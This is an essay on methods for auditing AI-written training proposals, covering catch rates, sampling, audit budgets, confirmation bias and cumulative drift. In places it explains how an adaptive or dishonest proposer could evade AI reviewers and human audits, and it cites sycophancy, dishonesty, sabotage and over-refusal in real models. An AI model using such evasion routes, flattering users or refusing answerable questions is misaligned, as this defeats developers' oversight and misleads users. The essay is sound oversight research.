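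Heng Li, a critic of AI reviewing, raises a related objection in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). He argues that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or dedicated reviewer would, so they couldn't properly judge the scientific depth of the reviews. He also cites research suggesting that AI models think alike, which would make GPT-5.5 a poor judge of a review by Claude. The editors' preferences partly address the second point, but ten pairs are too few to support a precise figure.

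Li is also critical of tests that use planted errors. He accepts that AI is good at spotting errors but says that such tests have little in common with ordinary reviewing in the life sciences, where the important question is often whether the main idea holds up. AAAI-26, a large AI conference, surveyed authors about the AI reviews it had provided. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones in more categories than the reverse, but named weak judgement of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness as the main faults.

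This criticism is fair if the aim is to help an author improve a paper. Reviewers of training proposals have a narrower job, and a missed flaw can do more damage than an unhelpful comment, so known flaws test them better. Preferences still matter when a person has to act on the review, because a correct warning is useless if the person doesn't understand it. Developers could measure both by planting a flaw, giving the review to a person who doesn't know about it, and recording whether that person rejects the proposal.

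### Why a good average can hide a serious weakness

All these tests measure how often a reviewer succeeds on flaws that somebody else chose. If a share $w_i$ of the planted flaws are of type $i$, and the reviewer catches a share $c_i$ of that type, its overall catch rate is

$$\bar c = \sum_i w_i\, c_i$$

The tester sets $w_i$, but in real use they depend on the proposer. Suppose there are 40 flaws of each of five types, and the reviewer catches 39, 37, 36, 30 and 6 of them. Its overall rate is 148 out of 200, or 74%. If a proposer learns to submit only the last type, the rate falls to 15%, although the reviewer hasn't changed. Reporting results for each type would show the lowest $c_i$, which the average doesn't, but the proposer might still find a type that the tester never thought of.

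A larger test doesn't solve this problem. If a reviewer catches all 300 flaws planted in a test, the tester can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of flaws chosen in the same way. But this holds only if future flaws are a random sample from the same source, which they won't be if the proposer adapts to the reviewer.

The first set of errors in Litvak's test was too easy, and the AI models found so many that the test was useless for comparing them. Litvak and Claude revised the errors a few times, after which the best system found 71%. A tester who had stopped at the first set would have concluded that the reviewers were nearly perfect. Ebadian and colleagues likewise call their accuracy figures optimistic, noting that nobody in their setting was trying to mislead the reviewer.

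A proposer doesn't need a hidden aim to adapt, because training on the reviewer's verdicts can be enough, as with Lin and colleagues' predictor. Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any training. If a reviewer catches a flawed proposal 95% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If a reviewer has a 5% chance of approving a flawed proposal on each independent attempt, the chance that it approves at least one in 14 attempts is 51%. An honest proposer that keeps revising its work after each rejection could therefore get a bad proposal approved by luck. Developers should count how many times a proposal has been resubmitted and become more suspicious as the number rises.

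Developers should also let the red-team proposer adapt during the test. It could submit proposals in up to a fixed number of rounds and see the verdicts after each one. The developers would then report the average catch rate, along with the rate for each round and each type of flaw. They would also need to hold back some flaws for a final check. Ebadian and colleagues warn that models trained on their benchmark might learn superficial signs of an edited proposal instead of how to recognise bad methods, and they have made only part of the benchmark public.

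Developers learn more from such a test when the red team succeeds than when it fails. If the red team gets flawed proposals through, the reviewer has a weakness that a real proposer could also find. If it fails, developers know only that this red team couldn't do it with the time and information it had. A model instructed to submit flawed proposals may also try less hard than one pursuing its own aim. If the catch rate is still falling when the test ends, for example from 90% in the first round to 50% in the tenth, developers should expect a proposer with more attempts to do even better.

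## Human audits, their budget and their ground truth

When an AI reviewer flags a real proposal, someone has to find out whether the flag is correct. Tests with planted flaws don't require this because the tester already knows the right answer. Human experts check a real proposal by auditing it, which means examining it in depth. Their conclusion becomes the ground truth, the best available answer to whether the proposal was bad. Because experts are scarce, developers have an audit budget, which limits how many proposals the experts can examine or how many hours they can spend.

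### What an audit can consist of

| Audit | What it can establish | Time needed | Why experts may still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reading | Whether the data and settings are correct and match the description | From minutes for a few settings to a working week for 2,400 examples | They expect different effects from the same data |
| Reproduction | Whether the proposer's results follow from its data and code | Usually at least as long as the original runs | They differ on how closely the results must match |
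| Trial training run | How a copy trained on the change behaves in chosen tests | Half an hour for a small model, far longer for a frontier one | They differ on which tests matter and how much harm is acceptable |
| Later observation | How the change turns out in real use | Weeks or months | Other changes may have caused the result |

Reading a proposal usually uses less of the audit budget than other checks. Finding a problem this way can be enough to reject the proposal, for example if a dataset contains test questions, but finding none is much weaker evidence that the proposal is sound.

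Reproduction catches results that the proposer misreported or got by luck. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that carries out research projects and records every step. In a genetics project, the system reported that the odds of a link to autoimmune disease were 2.91 times as high for one group of genes as for others. The researchers repeated the analysis with a fixed list of disease genes and got 2.44, a smaller effect that still supported the finding. The system had also reported that these genes were more often suitable drug targets. This link weakened when the researchers accounted for how much scientists had already recorded about each gene. The original analysis had ignored this factor, so rerunning its code would have confirmed the stronger claim.

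A trial training run gives the most direct evidence of behaviour before adoption, but only for the behaviours that somebody tests. Later observation can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, but only after developers have adopted the change. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that developers may never detect a flaw that reaches a trained model, and that fixing one is expensive because they have to retrain the model. The paper also describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues to look back at known defects and record how much review each one received and how long it took to discover. This would let developers correct their records, though it wouldn't prevent the original mistake. If auditors clear a dataset in March and it turns out to be harmful in September, the reviewer that approved it should lose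 its credit for a correct verdict.

Experts can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the verdict. For example, a trial run might make a model eight points better at maths and two points more likely to refuse harmless requests. Whether that is a bad proposal depends on what the developers want, which is another reason to define harm in advance. Disagreement also limits how precisely anyone can measure a reviewer. If two experts give different verdicts on 10% of proposals, at least one is wrong each time they disagree, so on average at least 5% of their verdicts are wrong, which is a serious problem if only 1% of proposals are bad.

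### Choosing which flagged proposals to audit

Suppose 1,000 proposals arrive and 10 of them are bad. The AI reviewer catches 70% of bad proposals and has a 5% false-positive rate, so it flags 7 bad proposals and about 49 good ones, or 56 in total. If the experts can afford 20 audits and choose flagged proposals at random, they will find an average of

$$20 \times \frac{7}{56} = 2.5$$

bad proposals. With 20 random audits from the full 1,000, they would find only 0.2, so the reviewer makes each audit about twelve times as productive.

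The developers still have to decide what to do with the other 36 flagged proposals. If they reject them all, they lose about 31 good changes. If they adopt them all, they let in four or five bad ones, in addition to the three the reviewer missed.

They can do better by ranking the flags. Suppose the reviewer rates 16 of the 56 as strongly suspect and the other 40 as weakly suspect. Some of the changes have wide effects, such as a new rubric for all of a model's training, while others affect a single narrow task. In the table below, a bad change with wide effects does 20 times as much harm as one with narrow effects.

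| Kind of flagged proposal | Number | Bad | Harm from each bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly suspect, wide effects | 4 | 1 | 20 |
| Strongly suspect, narrow effects | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Weakly suspect, wide effects | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Weakly suspect, narrow effects | 30 | 1 | 1 |

The expected harm of a proposal is the probability that it is bad multiplied by the harm it would do if it were. This is ¼ × 20 = 5 for a strongly suspect change with wide effects and 2 for a weakly suspect one. For a strongly suspect change with narrow effects it is only about 0.3. With 20 audits, the three ways of choosing give these average results:

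| Order of audits | Bad proposals found (of 7) | Harm prevented (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5 | 16 |
| Most suspect first | 5.2 | 26 |
| Highest expected harm first | 4.0 | 42 |

Ranking proposals by expected harm prevents far more harm than ranking them by suspicion, even though ranking by suspicion finds the most bad proposals. Developers who judged their auditors by the number of bad proposals found would wrongly choose to rank by suspicion here.

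Some software developers already use AI to direct their attention in a similar way. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to decide which changes to concentrate on, and 13% used it to choose between pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for approval.

The gains depend on the quality of the estimates. If the reviewer's suspicion scores are uninformative, ranking by suspicion does no better than choosing at random. Estimates of harm can also be wrong, especially for a change that looks routine. A fixed ranking is also predictable, so a proposer could learn that changes described as minor are rarely audited. Developers can reduce this risk by judging a change's reach themselves instead of relying on the proposer's description, and by choosing a few of the 20 audits at random.

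### Why auditors must also examine unflagged proposals

An audit of flagged proposals shows how often the reviewer's flags are right, but not how many bad proposals the reviewer missed. Seven correct flags could mean that it caught all seven bad proposals, or only seven of seventy. To find out, the experts have to examine some of the 944 proposals it approved.

Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen unflagged proposals and find nothing wrong. As with the test of 300 planted flaws, they can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of unflagged proposals are bad, because if 1% were bad, a random sample of 300 would include no bad ones only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}$).

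An upper limit of 1% still allows about nine bad proposals among the 944. If the reviewer caught seven and missed nine, its catch rate would be only 44%. In the example it missed three, and a random sample of 300 has a 32% chance of including none of them. With only twenty clean audits, the upper limit would be 14%, which is almost useless for judging a reviewer when bad proposals are this rare.

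The 1% limit also holds only if the audits are accurate. If experts recognise only half of the bad proposals they examine, the limit doubles to about 2%. If they also wrongly condemn 1% of good proposals, 300 audits will produce about three false alarms, as many as the bad proposals that the reviewer missed in the whole batch. A second, more thorough audit of each apparent miss would remove most of these false alarms, and would take little extra work because there should be few apparent misses.

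Neither the proposer nor the reviewer should know in advance which proposals the experts will examine. Otherwise, a dishonest model could behave well only on those, and the sample wouldn't represent the rest.

### Stratified sampling

With a budget of 200 audits, developers could pick 200 of the 1,000 proposals at random, but they would probably get only one or two bad ones. Stratified sampling divides the proposals into groups, called strata, and takes a separate random sample from each. Developers can then examine a larger share of the groups where they expect problems, and correct for this when they calculate the total:

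$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of proposals in group $h$, $N$ is the total number, and $\hat p_h$ is the share of bad ones in that group's sample.

Suppose experts audit all 56 flagged proposals and find 7 bad ones, then audit 300 of the 944 unflagged ones and find 1. Pooling the samples gives 8 bad proposals out of 356, or 2.2%, which is more than twice the true rate because the experts audited a much larger share of the flagged group. They audited only about a third of the unflagged group, so the one bad proposal they found there should count as about three. This gives an estimate of 10 bad proposals out of 1,000, of which the reviewer caught about 70%.

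But this estimate depends heavily on one case. The real number of misses could plausibly be from 1 to about 15, which would put the catch rate between about a third and nearly 90%. To narrow the range, developers would need many more audits, or results from several batches reviewed by the same unchanged model.

In stratified sampling, each proposal must belong to exactly one group, and the developers must know how large each group is. They must also choose proposals at random within every group, including groups they think are safe, because the estimate won't cover any group they skip.

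### Prediction-powered inference

Developers have an AI verdict on every proposal but a human verdict on only a few. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines the two. It starts with the average AI verdict on all $N$ proposals and corrects it by the average error that humans find in a random sample of $n$:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j)$$

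The AI verdict $f$ is 1 for a flag and 0 for an approval, and the human verdict $Y$ is 1 for a bad proposal and 0 for a good one. In the example, the reviewer flags 5.6% of the proposals. Suppose experts audit 200 of them at random and find that the reviewer raised ten false alarms and missed one bad proposal. Its flag rate is too high by 9 in 200, or 4.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the share of bad proposals is 1.1%.

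The reviewer doesn't have to be accurate or honest for this to work, because the audits measure its errors. But the audited proposals must be a random sample of the batch, and the human verdicts must be right. The developers also can't have used the same 200 audits to adjust the reviewer, since it would then look more accurate on those proposals than on the rest. The sample must be large enough to include both kinds of error, which is difficult when the reviewer misses only three proposals in a thousand.

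An estimate that meets these conditions is valid but may still be imprecise. The table shows the standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 1%) for three ways of using 200 audits.

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the AI verdicts | 0.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference with plain flags | 1.4 |
| All 56 flagged proposals and 144 unflagged ones | 0.4 |

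Prediction-powered inference does worst here because the reviewer's false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Later versions of the method can give the AI verdicts less weight when those verdicts don't help. The method is much more useful for common problems. Suppose 40% of proposed datasets contain at least one wrong answer, and the reviewer judges 90% of datasets correctly. If the reviewer has judged many more datasets than the experts can audit, the method needs fewer than half as many audits as plain random sampling for the same precision.

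### Auditing with an AI assistant

An AI assistant could help each expert find more in the same time. Queen and colleagues tested this with AI audit agents, which can search a research project's records and answer questions about them.

The researchers inserted 36 errors into a system-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, each misrepresenting the underlying results. Language models had suggested 75 errors, and the researchers removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that nobody could realistically find in the time available. Eight machine learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four received only the paper and its code and were told not to use any AI tools. The other four also had the project's saved records and an audit agent.

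| | Paper and code only | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of reports that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

People with an audit agent found 14 times as many inserted errors, but this ratio is very uncertain because the four people in the comparison group found only one error in total. The comparison group also couldn't use AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of this agent, or of the saved records, from the benefit of having any AI help. An expert with an ordinary coding assistant might have done nearly as well.

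Even with the agent, each person found only about a tenth of the errors. If an audit of a training proposal were equally incomplete, a clean result would be very weak evidence that the proposal had no problems. The remaining 19 reports in the audit group matched no inserted error. Some may have been real problems in the original paper and others false alarms. The researchers didn't count how many there were of each, so we don't know how much of an expert's time the agent would waste.

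A separate experiment suggests that audits depend heavily on good records. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report, altered 25 of them, and asked AI auditors to identify the altered ones. The best auditor's F1 score was 0.965 with full access to the records and 0.268 with only the report. Auditors also did worse on two other systems, whose records were harder to search. In one case, only three of six auditors noticed an inflated figure in a report (58.7% instead of 44.3%), because the summary of the data pointed to another file for the true value. Developers can therefore reduce the effort an audit takes by requiring proposers to save their work in an organised form.

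All these errors were mismatches between a claim and a record. An audit agent can catch such errors by checking the record, but it has no record to check when it must predict how a dataset will affect a model that nobody has trained yet.

### Confirmation bias

An auditor who knows the reviewer's verdict may show confirmation bias by looking mainly for evidence that supports it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge answers from an AI system that they know is usually but not always right.

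In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed on their own, then answered again after talking to a language model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. But the model's answers were right 75% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answers.

Half the participants received written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made no significant difference overall, but these participants did better than the others on the questions the model got wrong. The second result came from an unplanned analysis, so it needs to be replicated. It is still encouraging, because an auditor is most useful when the AI reviewer is wrong.

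More time didn't solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Some also received a list of points to check, written by the model that had given the answer. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it, and the model again got 75%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

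The participants weren't specialists, and the models were from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era. Experts auditing proposals in their own field should do better. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data from an earlier experiment with more optimistic results and concluded that its participants probably did well partly because they knew things the model didn't. Experts will have less of this advantage as models improve.

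This bias would also undermine the sampling methods. If an expert approves a bad proposal because the AI reviewer approved it, the audit records the reviewer's mistake as a correct verdict, and the reviewer's measured catch rate is too high. To prevent this, developers can mix flagged and unflagged proposals and have the expert record a verdict before seeing the reviewer's. However, the expert may then spend hours looking for a flaw the reviewer has already found. A reasonable compromise is to reveal the reviewer's argument after the expert's first verdict, let the expert revise the verdict, and keep both versions.

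### Pressure on reviewers' time

These precautions all take time, and experience with code suggests that the time people have for review doesn't grow as fast as AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling completed pull requests per engineer. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

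The company reached its goal after ten months. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39 | 21 |
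| An automated AI review | 19 | 84 |

The total number of pull requests that received a human review more than doubled, because there were so many more pull requests. But the typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. So most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment, which leave the least evidence of careful reading.

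He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures miss many kinds of defect, and the study covers one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of pull requests written by AI agents in popular public projects, and people helped review only about 16%. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. AI-written code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than human-written code.

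If training proposals followed the same pattern as the company's pull requests, the earlier example would have about 174 flags and 30 audits instead of 56 flags and 20 audits. The experts would examine 17% of the flagged proposals instead of 36%, even though their budget had grown by half. They might also be tempted to do each audit faster, which would make the ground truth less accurate, and the figures would not show it.

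Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to check whether people still understand the work they approve. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a new dataset or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the meeting. At least one of them must thoroughly understand each part of the design, code and process. If they don't, they have to stop work on it until they do. Only a sample of the work needs an audit, and the possibility of being chosen may encourage everyone to read more carefully.

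Comprehension audits are a response to a change in how researchers work. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". But a comprehension audit tests the team's understanding rather than the proposal itself, and a team could explain every detail of a dataset that later makes a model dishonest. The proposed standard doesn't require anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry understands them well enough.

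## Which findings from code review carry over to training proposals

Much of the evidence on reviewing work from a possibly dishonest proposer comes from code. In test settings, combining AI review with a limited number of human audits can lower the rate of undetected sabotage. But the best AI auditor that Redwood Research tested on machine learning code located the sabotage only about half the time.

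The benefit depends on conditions that the designers of a test can usually arrange:

1. Developers can run the code before they approve it.
2. The harm is in a particular place, so a reviewer can point an auditor to it.
3. Somebody finds out fairly soon whether an approved change was bad.
4. Developers can undo a bad change.
5. Each change is good or bad by itself, so the total harm depends on how many bad ones get through.
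6. The proposer and the reviewer stay the same, however many changes the developers approve.

### A patch and a dataset

The table compares a code patch (a small edit to a program) with a proposed set of 2,400 training examples, about the size of the dataset that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Opus 4.8.

| | Code patch | 2,400 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Can developers test it before approval? | Yes, often in minutes | Only by training a copy, and only for behaviours they think to test |
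| Does the harm have an identifiable location? | Usually a line or a function | Sometimes, as with a copied test question, but it may be spread across the whole set |
| How soon does anyone learn the truth? | Often within days, though some faults stay hidden for years | Half an hour for a small trial run, months for an effect that appears only in use |
| Can developers undo it? | Usually, by removing the patch and keeping later ones | Only by returning to an earlier model, retraining or adding corrective training |
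| Do small effects add up? | Sometimes, as when many patches each slow a program slightly | Often, because every change acts on the same weights |
| Does approval change a future proposer or reviewer? | Not unless the patch affects the software that trains or runs them | Yes, if the trained model will propose or review later changes |

The differences are partly a matter of degree. For instance, a patch to the software that prepares training data has most of the problems in the right-hand column. Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report lists code backdoors and poisoned training data as separate pathways to catastrophic harm, but a model could use either to help a later misaligned model.

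Several of these differences affected an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial alone, and the combined model did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. But the release process had no test for sycophancy, and the model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

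OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The reversal was fast, but it removed the whole update, whereas a programmer can often remove one faulty patch and keep the rest. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, which is plausible but not proven.

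Undoing a training change can also remove something useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company dropped the business training that had contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misconduct in a simulated retail business, but without that training it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

### What carries over for each kind of review

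The case for trusting a weaker reviewer carries over fairly well. A model too limited to deceive developers about code is probably too limited to deceive them about data, and it can still do narrow checks such as looking for test questions in a dataset. But developers need to keep the reviewer's weights fixed, or training on the data it approves may change it. They also have to give it the results of trial runs, because it can't run a dataset the way it runs a program.

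A weaker reviewer might even be at less of a disadvantage with training proposals than with code. In the Backdoor Code game, greater general ability helped models insert faults much more than it helped them find faults. But when Ye and colleagues asked models to predict the side effects of training data, larger models weren't always more accurate. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a weak, trusted model can use trial results well, so this advantage is speculative.

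Having a copy of the proposer review training proposals carries the same risks of shared errors and leniency as having it review code. Training also changes the reviewer. Approving a patch leaves the copy unchanged, but approving training for its own model changes the next proposer and the next copy in the same direction. If the training makes the model slightly more flattering, the next proposer may write slightly more flattering examples, and the next copy may not flag them as unusual. Their agreement can't show how much both have changed, so developers should also have an older, unchanged copy review each proposal.

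It is unknown whether copies of a model make the same mistakes about the effects of training, but one result suggests that related models might. Ye and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models a list of eight effects. For 20% of the datasets, none of the three chose the intended effect. However, the search that produced these datasets favoured ones that AI auditors misjudge, so the figure may not apply to ordinary data.

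Critique carries over best when the critic can point to the flaw. It can point to a copied question in a dataset much as it can to a faulty line of code, and a fairly weak judge can check either. If the harm is spread across the dataset, the critic needs to predict a test result instead, such as that a copy of the model trained on the data will accept users' false statements at least ten percentage points more often than a copy trained on ordinary data. Developers can check this with a trial run, and one run can test the predictions of several critics. They should score the critics on accuracy, because a critic that can make unlimited predictions will occasionally be right by luck. The published experiments have tested critique and debate on answers and code, but not on predictions of this kind.

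Human audits change the most between code review and training proposals. Random sampling still gives a sound estimate of how many proposals are bad, provided that each one is good or bad by itself and the auditors can tell which. They may not be able to tell by reading alone, since the biased data in Wang and colleagues' experiment had passed screening by people as well as language models. An audit budget for training proposals therefore has to cover trial runs and tests of the model that results from many approved changes.

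People can sometimes find problems by examining a trained model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI auditing agent examined five models from Anthropic. They correctly identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage the company and didn't flag the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal their behaviour, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate. The result also doesn't show whether an auditor would notice a slow change that nobody intended.

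An audit is useful only if its findings can stop a proposal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the updated GPT-4o felt slightly off, but the company released it because the measured results were good. It has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements, even when the metrics look fine.

### Why some training proposals may be easier to check

One could argue that the comparison with code review is too pessimistic. A new line in a policy or a change of learning rate takes seconds to read, while a program may have thousands of lines that interact. Most training proposals are also in plain language, so an expert who doesn't write code can review them. Developers can test proposals with trial runs, too. These runs may not reveal a harm, but running a program may not either, because a hidden fault may need one particular input to trigger it.

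This is a good argument for proposals with a specific, measurable purpose. If a proposer claims that a new learning rate will improve maths without making the model refuse more requests, a few trial runs may settle both points more convincingly than reading the proposal.

It is less convincing as a claim that short proposals are easy to judge. When Claude Opus 5 saw the sound and flawed versions of Ebadian and colleagues' short proposals separately, it rated the sound version higher in only 68.8% of pairs. On Redwood Research's much longer codebases, the best auditor would rate a sabotaged codebase as more suspicious than an honest one about 77% of the time. These figures give no sign that short proposals are easier to judge, though they don't show that short proposals are harder either, because the models and flaws were different.

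Plain language also makes it easier for a bad proposal to sound careful. Ebadian and colleagues found that models sometimes favoured a flawed design because it was more detailed, more open about its methods or closer to common practice. In one case, a model noticed that a design leaked information it shouldn't have used, but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak, while the other version hadn't specified that step. Such leaks are among the easier flaws to locate, and they made up only 2.8% of the planted flaws. The largest category, at 20.5%, was comparisons in which something else changed along with the factor under study.

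How well a small trial predicts a dataset's effect on other models depends on the behaviour. Among Ye and colleagues' datasets that led a small model to write as if it lived in the nineteenth century, 85% had the same effect on all five other models tested. Among those that led it to behave unsafely about drunk driving, only 55% did. A developer could therefore rely on small trials more for some harms than for others, but would first have to measure how well the trials predict each harm.

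Training proposals are short, which saves the reviewer time, and trial runs can catch much of what reading misses. Neither helps much with a harm too small to notice in any one proposal.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a model answers honestly 90% of the time, and developers approve 100 training changes that each lower this rate by 0.2 percentage points. If nothing raises the rate again, the model ends at 70%.

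Checking each change separately would miss almost all of this. If the developers ask 1,000 questions before and after each change and reject any statistically significant drop, they will reject only about three of the 100 changes. Random variation alone would lead them to reject two or three even if none of the changes had any effect. To detect a drop of 0.2 points reliably, they would need roughly 350,000 questions for each version of the model.

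The total is this large only because all the changes push in the same direction. If each were equally likely to raise or lower honesty by 0.2 points, the total after 100 changes would typically be about two points up or down. Drift is therefore most worrying when something consistently favours one direction, such as a reward for pleasing users, a biased data filter or a reviewer that always overlooks the same fault.

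Developers can detect this gradual loss by comparing each new model with a fixed earlier one as well as with its immediate predecessor. After 20 changes in this example, the total loss is four points, and a test with the same 1,000 questions has about an 80% chance of detecting it. With a weaker check like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which was sure to catch only drops of more than 11 to 13 points, the developers might not notice the loss until they had made 55 to 65 changes.

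They need to keep the earlier model, not just its scores, so that they can give both models new questions. This protects against a proposer that has learned the old questions, and it keeps the comparison fair when tests change. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 warns that some scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because the company had updated its evaluations.

The same card shows how much the choice of comparison matters. On questions about people where the passage contains the answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 88.1% of the time, Mythos Preview 84.6%, Opus 4.7 81.3% and Opus 4.8 72.1%. Opus 4.8 is 9.2 points below Opus 4.7 but 16 points below Sonnet 4.6. About 97% of Opus 4.8's errors were answers of "cannot be determined", so Anthropic attributes the decline to excessive caution, not bias. These are different models, not repeated updates of one model, so the figures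 don't establish that small changes caused the decline.

Medical regulators face a similar problem, which they call bio-creep. If each new treatment can be slightly worse than the last, a series of approvals can lead to one that is much worse than the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for software that diagnoses disease. They scored it on sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. To be acceptable, a new version had to be better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

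In one simulation, the developer kept proposing versions that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, switching which measure got worse each time. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the final specificity, and the results for sensitivity were almost the same.

| What each new version had to be acceptable against | Slowly worsening proposals (%) | Mixed proposals (%) |
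|---|---|---|
| No new versions allowed | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| The latest approved version | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| The first version only | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Every approved version | 78.1 | 79.9 |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed a steady decline, though it worked well with the mixed proposals. Comparing only with the first version prevented the steady decline but allowed the software to lose later improvements. A developer who wants to keep those improvements should therefore compare each new model with every version approved so far. The policy that did this in the simulation also used stricter statistical tests, which probably explains some of its success.

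Stricter approval policies can delay improvements. When every proposal was a large improvement, the policy that used every approved version reached about the same final specificity as the others but took longer, so its average over the period was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for the policy that used only the latest version. Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy they studied can control errors indefinitely without rejecting many good changes. They suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years. AI developers would probably need this more often because they release models so frequently.

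Developers can detect drift without finding a single change that caused it. If 20 changes each lower a score by 0.2 points, the score falls by four points, but removing any one change restores only 0.2. The developers may have to return to an earlier model and add back only the most valuable changes, or train the current model to correct the drift and then check what else that training changed.

### An experiment that would test transfer

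To test directly whether findings from code review carry over, researchers could give the same reviewers 400 code patches and 400 training datasets. Half of each would be bad, which would provide enough bad cases to compare the reviewers' catch rates. The harm would be in one place in half of the bad patches and half of the bad datasets, and spread across several edits or many examples in the rest. This would help separate the effect of the type of material from the effect of whether the harm is concentrated or spread out.

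To determine which datasets are bad, the researchers could train three copies of a small model on each dataset and compare them with copies trained on ordinary data. They would count a dataset as bad if at least two of its three copies showed a harm defined in advance. If each run took half an hour, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment, the 1,200 runs would take about 600 hours on one graphics processor, plus time for the comparison copies.

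Ye and colleagues' public collection could supply some of the datasets with spread-out harm. However, newer reviewers may have seen it in training, and because it was designed to surprise AI auditors, it would make training data seem harder to review than it is. The researchers would do better to include new datasets and choose the bad ones without looking at any reviewer's results.

A trusted model, a copy of the proposer, and a critic with a separate judge would each review all 800 cases at the same false-positive rate. Human experts, guided by the AI verdicts, would then spend the same number of hours auditing each kind of proposal. In another version, the reviewers would also see results from a trial run, but not the results of the tests that determine the ground truth. The total cost should include that run.

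For each method, let $b$ be the share of bad proposals that get through when experts choose their audits at random, and $m$ the share that get through when the method guides them. The researchers could measure transfer as

$$T = \frac{1 - m_{\text{training}}/b_{\text{training}}}{1 - m_{\text{code}}/b_{\text{code}}}$$

Suppose a method reduces the share of bad patches that get through review from 50% to 10%, but the share of bad datasets only from 50% to 30%. It removes 80% of the misses for code and 40% for training data, so $T$ is 40/80, or 0.5. A value near 1 would mean that the benefit carries over almost fully. If $T$ were low for spread-out harm but close to 1 for harm in one place, the location of the harm would explain most of the difference between code and training data. If trial results raised $T$ to 1 or more without requiring excessive resources, that would support the view that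 training proposals are at least as easy to check as code.

Researchers can't test drift or the effect of approval on later proposers by judging proposals one at a time. To test these, they could have a small model propose its own training for 50 rounds, applying every approved change. They would compare four versions of the process, in which the reviewer either stays fixed or trains on the approved data, and the checks are against either the latest model or every approved one. They would repeat each version several times because training varies randomly, then test all the models on behaviours not used to approve or reject changes.
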